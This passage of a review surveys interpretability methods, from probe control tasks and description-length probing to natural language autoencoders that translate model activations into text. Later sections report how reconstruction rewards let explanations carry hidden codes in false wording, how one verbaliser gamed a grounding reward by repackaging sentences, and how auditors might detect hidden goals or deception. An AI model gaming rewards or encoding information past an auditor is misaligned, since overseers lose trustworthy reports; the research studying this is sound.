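All three look equally good on the real task. But the second can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence of how ELMo organises grammar.

Pimentel and colleagues disagree with using selectivity to choose a probe. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and an activation containing the information, because a probe can learn only from what is there. A probe's loss is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate of mutual information. They also question why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising words. The two papers measure different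 things, since a powerful probe is better for finding out whether information is present at all and a selective one for finding out whether it is accessible.

Random labels are an imperfect control because activations usually identify the word, and a probe needs only the word to look up its label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted a language model scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

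Control tasks are still in regular use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as the baseline for probes, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's version to part-of-speech labels. Other tasks need a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

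The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. It scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. The real probes scored higher than their controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the probes use more than position, though it doesn't rule out another shortcut.

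### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to try many probe sizes to find selective ones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a score that includes the effort of reaching it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them to Bob in as few bits as possible:

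1. They agree on a type of probe, its starting values and how to train it.
2. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the agreed probe on that block.
4. Alice compresses the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until no labels remain.

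If the first block has t₁ labels, the total description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on the earlier blocks)

where the sum covers every label after the first block. Alice never has to send the probe itself, because Bob can train an identical one.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. One property has a simple relationship to the activations, so the probe learns it quickly. The other is arbitrary, and the probe has to memorise many cases. The table gives the cost of each block, with the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label in brackets:

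| Block | Simple property | Arbitrary property |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 300 labels | 97 bits (0.8) | 221 bits (0.6) |
| Last 600 labels | 44 bits (0.95) | 309 bits (0.7) |
| Total | 241 bits | 630 bits |

After training on all 1,000 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate, but the description lengths would still differ by a factor of 2.6.

Voita and Titov found a starker case in ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. Their probe was more accurate on random part-of-speech labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet sending the real labels took only 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the random ones. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of the ten probe designs they tested, but the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. A second method, which counts the probe's weights directly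 as part of the description length, gave similar results.

The score also helped distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. When the researchers randomised the weights above ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites such criticism of ordinary probes as a reason to use information-theoretic methods, and uses one to study how far ahead models plan.

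Description lengths are comparable only when the probe type and the number of labels are the same. A long description length also doesn't prove that the property is hard for the model to use, because the model's later layers may be well adapted to a format that the probe learns slowly. For a text explanation, Alice and Bob would share the texts instead of the activations, and their probe would be a language model already trained on English. A private code would increase the description length, because Bob's model would have to learn the code from the labels. The increase would be small for a code with only two words, since a few examples are enough to learn it.

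### Present but not used

None of these measures shows that a model uses the information. A probe would read b perfectly from the toy model in the second section, which stored b prominently but ignored it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label.

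Deleting directions can cause damage whatever they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because it could see the word it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right without the property | Words right without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
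| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe of BERT could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label. Removing that information didn't harm BERT's performance. They also found no correlation between how accurately a probe could identify a property and how important that property was to BERT. They studied only six properties, too few to establish that no relationship exists, but the phrase example shows that a probe can find information that isn't necessary for the rest of the network.

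The comparison with random directions matters most for grammatical dependencies, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. Removing information about them cut BERT's accuracy to 7.1%, but this is weak evidence that they are vital, because the procedure deleted 738 of the activation's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones cut accuracy to 12.3%. In another check, the researchers gave the dependency labels back and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion must have removed other information too.

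The phrase result is also limited because the method removes only what a linear probe can find and tests only effects after the layer in question. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word from BERT, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so the information may have some use in that setting.

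Later work also distinguishes the information a model has from the information it uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of the information in a model's internal states reaches its logits. Information that doesn't reach them can't affect the choice of the next token, although attention may still carry it to later positions. An auditor who reads in a translation that a model has inferred the user's occupation should therefore treat this as a claim about what information the model has available. To find out whether the occupation influenced the answer, she would have to remove or change that information and run the model again.

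### Scoring written reasons

Researchers have also used usable information to score rationales, which are written reasons for an answer. A rationale can make an answer easy to predict simply by stating it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, therefore measured what a rationale R adds to an empty one, B, which only combines the question and the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, B is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is the conditional usable information:

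I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

To estimate it, they trained one language model to predict the answer from B and another to predict it from B and R together. If the first model gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8, the rationale scores log₂(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits. On questions that people had answered with detailed reasons, the score ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human judges. The score was close to zero on a dataset in which most rationales followed a template such as "A implies B".

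Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *RORA* that the score becomes unreliable when B reveals the answer, because almost no uncertainty is left for R to remove. On a set of true-or-false questions, rationales that only stated the answer scored 0.147, while human-written lists of relevant facts scored −0.038. Their alternative finds the words that reveal the answer, generates versions of the rationale with those words changed, and trains the evaluator to ignore them. With this method, the human-written facts scored 0.115 and the bare answers 0.038.

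Neither score measures whether a rationale reflects the model's actual reasoning, so a model that invents a good reason after choosing its answer would score well. Chen and colleagues found similar average scores for GPT-3 (0.92) and Google's LaMDA (0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. The rationales supported whatever answer the model gave. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their score doesn't measure whether a rationale is factually true.

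Conditional information is still useful for translations, with a different baseline. An auditor normally has the transcript, so the relevant quantity is

I_V(translation → Y | transcript)

When the model's weights are known, the score for a reader with unlimited computing power is zero, because she could work everything out from the transcript. A positive score for a real reader means that the translation gave her information she couldn't have worked out from the transcript, although the verbaliser may have worked it out instead of the model. It would be a mistake here to penalise a translation for stating the answer, because if Y is the planned rhyme "rabbit", the translation should contain that word.

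### The price of an explanation

An explanation could preserve everything by copying out the whole activation, so its length matters too. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder's features as a message that lets somebody rebuild the activation, and count the bits. If L₀ features are active out of a list of D, and each one's strength takes B bits, the message costs at most about

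L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

because the sender must identify each active feature and give its strength. An autoencoder for GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, at 7 bits each, costs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision costs 5,376.

The other extreme is a list with a separate feature for every possible 128-token passage, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues report that it needs 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the formula's two terms instead of adding them. The sum is about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, though by a smaller margin, and it explains only 93% of the variance. The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to send the list of features, which would be an astronomical number for a list of every possible passage.

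Choosing the explanation with the shortest description length can give a different result from the usual preference for fewer active features. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active 10% of the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder could add a third feature for "A and B together" and use the original two only when they occur alone. That reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, but raises the description length from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If A and B instead occur together 9% of the time, adding the third feature cuts the description length from 0.94 to 0.60 bits.

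In an experiment on handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. The one with the shortest description had learned pen strokes that many digits share. Those with more active features had learned small fragments, and those with very few had practically memorised whole digits. This fits the idea that short descriptions are easier to understand, but handwritten digits are a simple case. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that a reader can understand each feature separately, because a short description can still be unreadable.

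The compressed length of a text limits how much information it can carry. If a language model can compress a 100-token translation to 3 bits per token, the translation takes up 300 bits and can't convey more than that about its activation on average. A retrieval test, which checks whether the text is enough to identify its activation among many others, gives a lower bound on how much it conveys.

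## Rebuilding the activation from the text

Training an NLA rewards its verbaliser and reconstructor for a small error in the rebuilt activation. Researchers then convert the same error to FVE and report it as the finished NLA's score. A high FVE shows that the text carries a lot of information about the activation, but the text can still be false.

### The round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both the verbaliser and the reconstructor from the model they want to explain. The verbaliser is a full copy of the model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, and the activation replaces that token's embedding. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the verbaliser's description, and a learned final step turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

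If h is the activation, z the text and ĥ(z) the rebuilt activation, the loss is

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² ]

averaged over many activations and over the texts that the verbaliser might write for each.

The first of two training stages is supervised, because an untrained copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude saw only the text, not the activations. The verbaliser learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

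The second stage uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write texts that give a smaller reconstruction error. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new texts, and a penalty holds the verbaliser's wording close to what it learned in the first stage. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The supervised start and the penalty keep the text readable. Whether the text is also true depends on what the verbaliser learned from Claude's guesses and on whether true statements happen to help the reconstructor.

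### What rises with FVE

There is good evidence that the text becomes more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information that an activation should contain, given its input. For the NLAs of three Claude models, scores rose along with FVE, although some gains were small. For example, the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

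FVE was less useful for comparing different NLAs. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best results on four of the five tests. This is a loose comparison because the underlying models differ in many ways, but it suggests using FVE to track one training run rather than to rank NLAs for different models.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and used a harder test. They paired similar source texts that give opposite answers to a question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. A judge model had to answer the question from the NLA's text alone. Guessing between two answers gives a loss of about 0.69 nats. The NLA's text reduced the judge's loss by 0.19 to 0.29 nats after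 the supervised start, and by 0.31 to 0.49 nats later in training. So the texts came to include details of the particular source, not only its topic.

The same training made the texts less reliable. Lek and colleagues combined unsupported statements and writing defects into one index, which had a correlation with FVE of between 0.78 and 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during a training run will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes worse text. On the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that writing quality fell but the rate of false statements about the input stayed roughly flat.

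They also looked for hidden codes by changing the text and measuring FVE again. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory statements or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, but those changes also remove information.

These tests can detect a code in the wording or the order, but they can miss one made of false statements, such as writing "mouse" for "rabbit", because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false statement. A second reconstructor that never trained with the pair, like Dingeto's, is a better check for that kind of code.

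### Starting from false guesses

Claude's guesses are the only examples the verbaliser gets in training of what a description should look like. In July 2026, two researchers tested how much the guesses matter by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varying only the guesses.

The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, and the verbaliser learned to end every text with it. Reinforcement learning then removed the sentence in fewer than 100 of 780 steps. They attribute this to the limit of 150 tokens per text, because a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of those tokens.

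Next, they asked Claude to include a love of Carthage in its guesses, for instance by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. This was harder to separate from the useful content, but only 9% of the texts mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 texts in 1,000 still mentioned it, one of them in reference to a Carthage College, and neither expressed any fondness for the city.

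In the third experiment, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model then judged the statements that the finished NLAs produced for 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit where a statement was partly right.

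| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True statements after the supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True statements after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

"True" here means true of the source text, not necessarily of the activation, so the researchers call such statements "plausible". Even so, these NLAs have almost the same FVE, although one makes true statements about ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning also raised the normal NLA's FVE while cutting its share of true statements by almost two-thirds.

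The study used one small and fairly old model, a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, and an automated judge, so its 7.6% is not a general rate for NLAs. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true statements far more often, with a lower FVE of 0.61. But the low figure doesn't seem to come from a faulty setup, because Lek and colleagues, using a different judge, found that 92.6% of the statements from Anthropic's own released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted by the source. The comparison between the two starts is the stronger result because both used the same model, documents and training method.

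### How false text can rebuild an activation

One possible explanation is that a small amount of true content is enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the source correctly. The NLAs for open models typically write three paragraphs, the last of which is about the final token. Deleting that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affects it. The two researchers also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's guesses, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Reinforcement learning may have added other information to that paragraph, so the final token may not account for all of the 0.67. Still, a text can apparently get most of its score from one short passage and be wrong about nearly everything else.

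The other possibility is that the false statements vary with the source in a way that the reconstructor can learn. For any text z, the guess with the lowest average squared error is the mean of all the activations for which the verbaliser writes z:

best guess = E[ h | z ]

(If the guess must have length 1, it points in the direction of that mean.) The formula depends on which activations lead to which texts, not on what the texts mean. If the verbaliser tends to write about Portuguese fishing villages when the source is about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor will learn to map text about Portuguese fishing villages to an activation for Latin American crafts.

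There is weak evidence from an informal test that reconstructors depend on their partner's way of writing. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals and a collaborator of Anthropic, gave a reconstructor ordinary labels for sparse autoencoder features. The resulting vectors almost always matched the features very poorly. However, Neuronpedia suspects a flaw in the method, since a feature is not a whole activation.

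A verbaliser could also do well by copying the source. The reconstructor is made from the same model, so reading the same words would put it in nearly the same state. A copy would be true, but an auditor who has the transcript would learn nothing from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report some verbatim quotation, but their texts have fewer than 500 tokens, which is too short to copy many of the sources in full.

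### Finding one activation among a thousand

Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, independently developed a similar round trip for Qwen3-8B and tested it by retrieval. For each of 1,000 activations, he generated a text, rebuilt an activation from it and looked for the closest match among the originals. The correct original was the closest match 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time.

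Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this accuracy into a minimum number of bits. Suppose that all 1,000 candidates are equally likely, so that identifying one takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits. After retrieval, two kinds of uncertainty can remain. One is whether the match is right, which is worth at most 0.26 bits when the error rate is 4.3%. The other is which of the remaining 999 candidates is the right one if the match is wrong, which is worth at most 0.043 × log₂ 999 ≈ 0.43 bits. The text must therefore carry at least

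9.97 − 0.26 − 0.43 ≈ 9.3 bits

about which activation it came from. The true amount may be much higher, because a test with 1,000 candidates can't show more than 9.97 bits.

None of those bits has to come from a true description. A verbaliser that gave each activation its own serial number would score 100%. In one of Chalnev's examples, the source is about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the text is about Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the objects are wrong, but the text could still identify the right activation if few other sources involve a woman giving away countable objects. Chalnev writes that the result mostly confirms that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good.

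The text can also leave out the information someone wants from the activation. Given activations from simple arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =", the verbaliser mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. On medium-difficulty problems, a linear probe on the same activations identified the first digit of the answer every time.

Denamganaï measured both abilities on one released NLA, using its reconstructor to score the texts. The NLA's own text for an activation scored higher than texts for other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions of itself with one statement made false only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance.

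### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this, because the round trip tests whether a text is sufficient to recover an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. They imagine an explanation with two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state. If that is enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, the score would be the same if the second claim were missing, or were replaced by a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the second claim does change the rebuilt activation, the score depends on whether the change brings it closer to the original, not on whether the claim is true.

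They contrast reconstruction scores with an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That test could have refuted the claim about what the Texas feature does, whereas a reconstruction score could not, because any text from which the same activation can be rebuilt will score equally well.

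The argument is right about the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the score as proof. They recommend using NLA texts to form hypotheses and checking those by other means. This worked with early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts referred to that language long before the model used it, and often before the prompt gave any obvious clue. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. Once they had found these examples, their conclusion no longer depended on the NLA texts being accurate.

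Šekrst and Geld reply that the advice is sound in the cases that need it least. Auditors can check a hypothesis about an odd language switch. But for hidden goals or strategic deception in a deployed model, there may be no independent record to check against, in which case auditors can't confirm the hypothesis.

This reply somewhat understates what auditors can do, because the NLA makes one kind of intervention easy. In the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA text, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the real activation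 with the rebuilt one did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, so the rebuilt activation was not a full substitute for the original.

Šekrst and Geld propose turning this into a routine check. An auditor would edit the part of the text about what a state does. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score doesn't support that part, and she should mark it as unverified. If the activation changes, she can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the edited text predicts. The check works for suspected deception as well as for rhymes. It can show that a state influences a choice, but it can't show that the state is a belief, and the same limit applies to NLA statements about being tested. An auditor should therefore run this experiment on an NLA text about a hidden motive before counting the text as a finding.

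### Information that the loss ignores

So far the problem has been that reconstruction can reward false text. Lek and colleagues show that it can also fail to reward true and informative text. Let both the activation h and the guess u have length 1, as in the released NLAs. Then

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u

where h·u is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Let μ be the mean of the activations that are possible given the text. The expected loss is 2 − 2 μ·u, which is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ:

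best expected loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

The text affects this loss only through the mean of the activations it leaves possible. Two texts get the same expected reward if their means have the same length, even if they leave very different sets of activations possible.

Their example has four equally likely activations, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The table adds a second kind of partial text for comparison:

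| Text | Information | Length of the mean | Best expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" or "vertical" | 1 bit | 0 | 2 |
| "Right or up" or "left or down" | 1 bit | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| The exact direction | 2 bits | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left cancel, so the loss is the same as with no text. "Right or up" carries the same amount of information but removes most of the loss. Allowing guesses of any length wouldn't help, because the best expected loss would then be 1 − ‖μ‖², which also depends only on the mean, μ.

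Similarly, suppose a model's activations for "the user is lying" and "the user is honest" point in opposite directions. A text stating that the activation encodes a judgment about the user's honesty, but not which judgment, could be true and useful to an auditor without improving the reconstruction score, because it doesn't indicate the direction.

### Rewarding more than the mean

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text:

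x = a·h + b·ε

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set the mixture, with a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor estimates which part of x is noise, and a good text makes that estimate more accurate.

In the example, suppose the true activation points right, the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy divided by a is (0.55, 0.5). Right and up are then almost equally likely. Without a text, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The text "horizontal" rules out up, which changes the best estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the error to about 0.01. The text therefore gets a clear reward, although it got none before.

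The amount of noise matters. If the copy is almost all noise, the best estimate again depends only on the mean, and if it is almost clean, the reconstructor doesn't need the text. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise and λ = ln(a²/b²) runs from −8 (mostly noise) to 8 (mostly signal). Apart from a term that is the same for every text, R is a lower limit on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the activation after reading the text. With an ideal reconstructor, "horizontal" and "vertical" raise the average reward by about 0.69 nats, which is the 1 bit they carry.

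Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with the standard method on three models. A judge model answered questions about the source, such as its topic or tense, using only the NLA text. In a separate test, the judge compared each statement in the NLA text with the source.

| Model | Training | Questions right | Statements without support | Writing defects per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
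| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The Flow-NLA texts were about as informative as the standard ones and contained fewer unsupported statements. When the judge had to predict whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA did better on Gemma but worse on the other two models.

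Most of the statements still lacked support. The new reward, like the old one, favours any wording that helps predict the activation, including, as Lek and colleagues acknowledge, wording the source doesn't support. They also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the reward. The derivation shows that the standard loss leaves some information unrewarded, but not that rewarding this information should make a verbaliser invent less.

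## Checking the individual statements in a text explanation

A reconstruction score rates a whole text, but an auditor usually wants to rely on one statement in it, such as "the model suspects a test". To find out how far to trust that statement, a researcher can:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Compare each claim with the source, meaning the text the model had read when it produced the activation.
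3. Change or delete the claim, rebuild the activation from the new text, and measure how much worse the match is.
4. Intervene on the model itself if the source can't settle the claim.

### Comparing claims with the source

Researchers usually have a language model do the first two steps, and the instructions they give it affect the result. For example, the claim "the text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong" is false as a whole if the source mentions a different Korean king. But if the model splits it into "mentions a historical figure", "the figure is Korean" and "the figure is named Jungjong", two of the three claims are true.

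Researchers also need a rule for claims that the source neither states nor rules out. Suppose the source supports two claims out of ten, contradicts three and leaves five open. The judge in *how robust are natural language autoencoders* skipped claims whose truth it couldn't determine, which would give an accuracy of 2 out of 5, or 40%, in this example. Lek and colleagues count such claims as unsupported, which would give 2 out of 10, or 20%. Accuracy figures from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

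As in their comparison with Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues had one judge answer questions about the source from the NLA text alone and another compare each claim with the source. The second judge had to quote the source whenever it labelled a claim as supported or contradicted. The two judges gave these results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released:

| NLA for | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text in those claims |
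|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One example shows how a text can be both very informative and very inaccurate. In the source, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA text gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader still learns that the source is about somebody's real name.

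Some unsupported claims, like the planned rhyme "rabbit", correctly describe something the model itself computed, so the percentages in the third column overstate the error rate. Still, names like Tracy Ellzell suggest that the explanations often include invented details.

To see which claims tend to be right, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model extract and judge the claims that the text could settle. Claims about themes ("content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records") were right more often than claims about named people or specific details such as quotations. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that this NLA was right on 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Most false claims were at least related to the source. For instance, the NLA named a particular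 Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that chronicle.

Repetition can also help identify true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier ones. But neighbouring activations have much in common, so wrong guesses can recur too, and repeated claims are weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

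Training can reduce the number of false claims a verbaliser makes. After the usual 500 training steps, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* added 50 more in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Accuracy rose substantially with little harm to other abilities, except that the NLAs became worse at reporting concepts researchers had added to the activation. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges.

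Vague claims are more likely to be true, so accuracy needs to be reported with a measure of how informative each claim is. Denamganaï proposes the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of activations for which the claim is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it scores 0 bits. A claim true of half of activations scores 1 bit, and one true of one in a thousand scores about 10 bits.

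### Changing a claim and rebuilding the activation

A claim can be true of the source even if it was guessed rather than drawn from the activation. If a claim came from the activation and the reconstructor uses it, removing it should make the rebuilt activation less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The results for individual texts were so noisy that the reconstructor was only a weak check on any single claim.

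Deleting a claim also shortens the text, which could do some damage by itself. Dingeto instead replaced each claim with a different one and left the rest alone. He scored a text by

r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation and the real one, and c₀ is the average similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers r by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a claim is grounded if the change takes r from 0.84 to 0.76, but not if it takes it to 0.83.

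Whether a claim is grounded and whether it is true are separate questions, so there are four cases:

| | Grounded | Not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The text conveys real content of the activation | A lucky guess, or content that the reconstructor ignores or can get from the rest of the text |
| **False** | The wording carries information, but not the information it states | An invention that costs the text nothing in its score |

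Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The texts as a whole scored 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims, or about 32, were grounded at the 0.05 threshold. At thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, 4.2% and 1.6% were grounded, respectively.

These figures depend on the quality of the edits. A language model asked to change one claim may also rewrite the words around it, and the extra changes make the claim look grounded. Dingeto tried two editing models. One made a valid edit only 68% of the time, and its oversized edits inflated the apparent rate of grounding about sevenfold. He used the other, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

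The test also misses claims that reflect the activation. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time, so Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound. The test can miss a claim because the text repeats it. The NLA text for the couplet mentions the rabbit many times, and changing one mention leaves the others available to the reconstructor.

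Even so, most of the specific claims in these texts were probably guesses. Probes trained on the activations recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general meaning. Much of the detail was therefore missing from the activations, or at least not in a form that a simple probe could read. The score came mostly from the general meaning. Paraphrasing a text lowered r only from 0.84 to 0.75, while hiding all its content words lowered it to 0.04.

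Dingeto also tried to train the verbaliser to make grounded claims. The reward went up, but a separate audit showed no improvement, because the verbaliser had learned to merge and repackage its sentences in ways that raised the reward. Generating five texts and having a judge pick the most truthful one only reduced the share of false claims from 75% to 69%.

### False wording that works as a code

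In one of Dingeto's synthetic stories, Mia is in a forest with a compass. After the point where Dingeto took the activation, she juggles and finds a bead. The verbaliser wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, then painted and found a shell. The reconstruction was still excellent, with r = 0.94.

| Claim | Truth | Drop in r when changed | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True, not grounded |
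| market | forest | 0.10 | False, grounded |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 | False, grounded |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 | False, grounded |
| shell | bead | 0.00 | False, not grounded |

The reconstruction depends on three false claims and hardly at all on the only true one. "Paint" is the clearest sign of a problem, because the activation could not have contained Mia's later activity. The word must have carried some other information from the verbaliser to the reconstructor.

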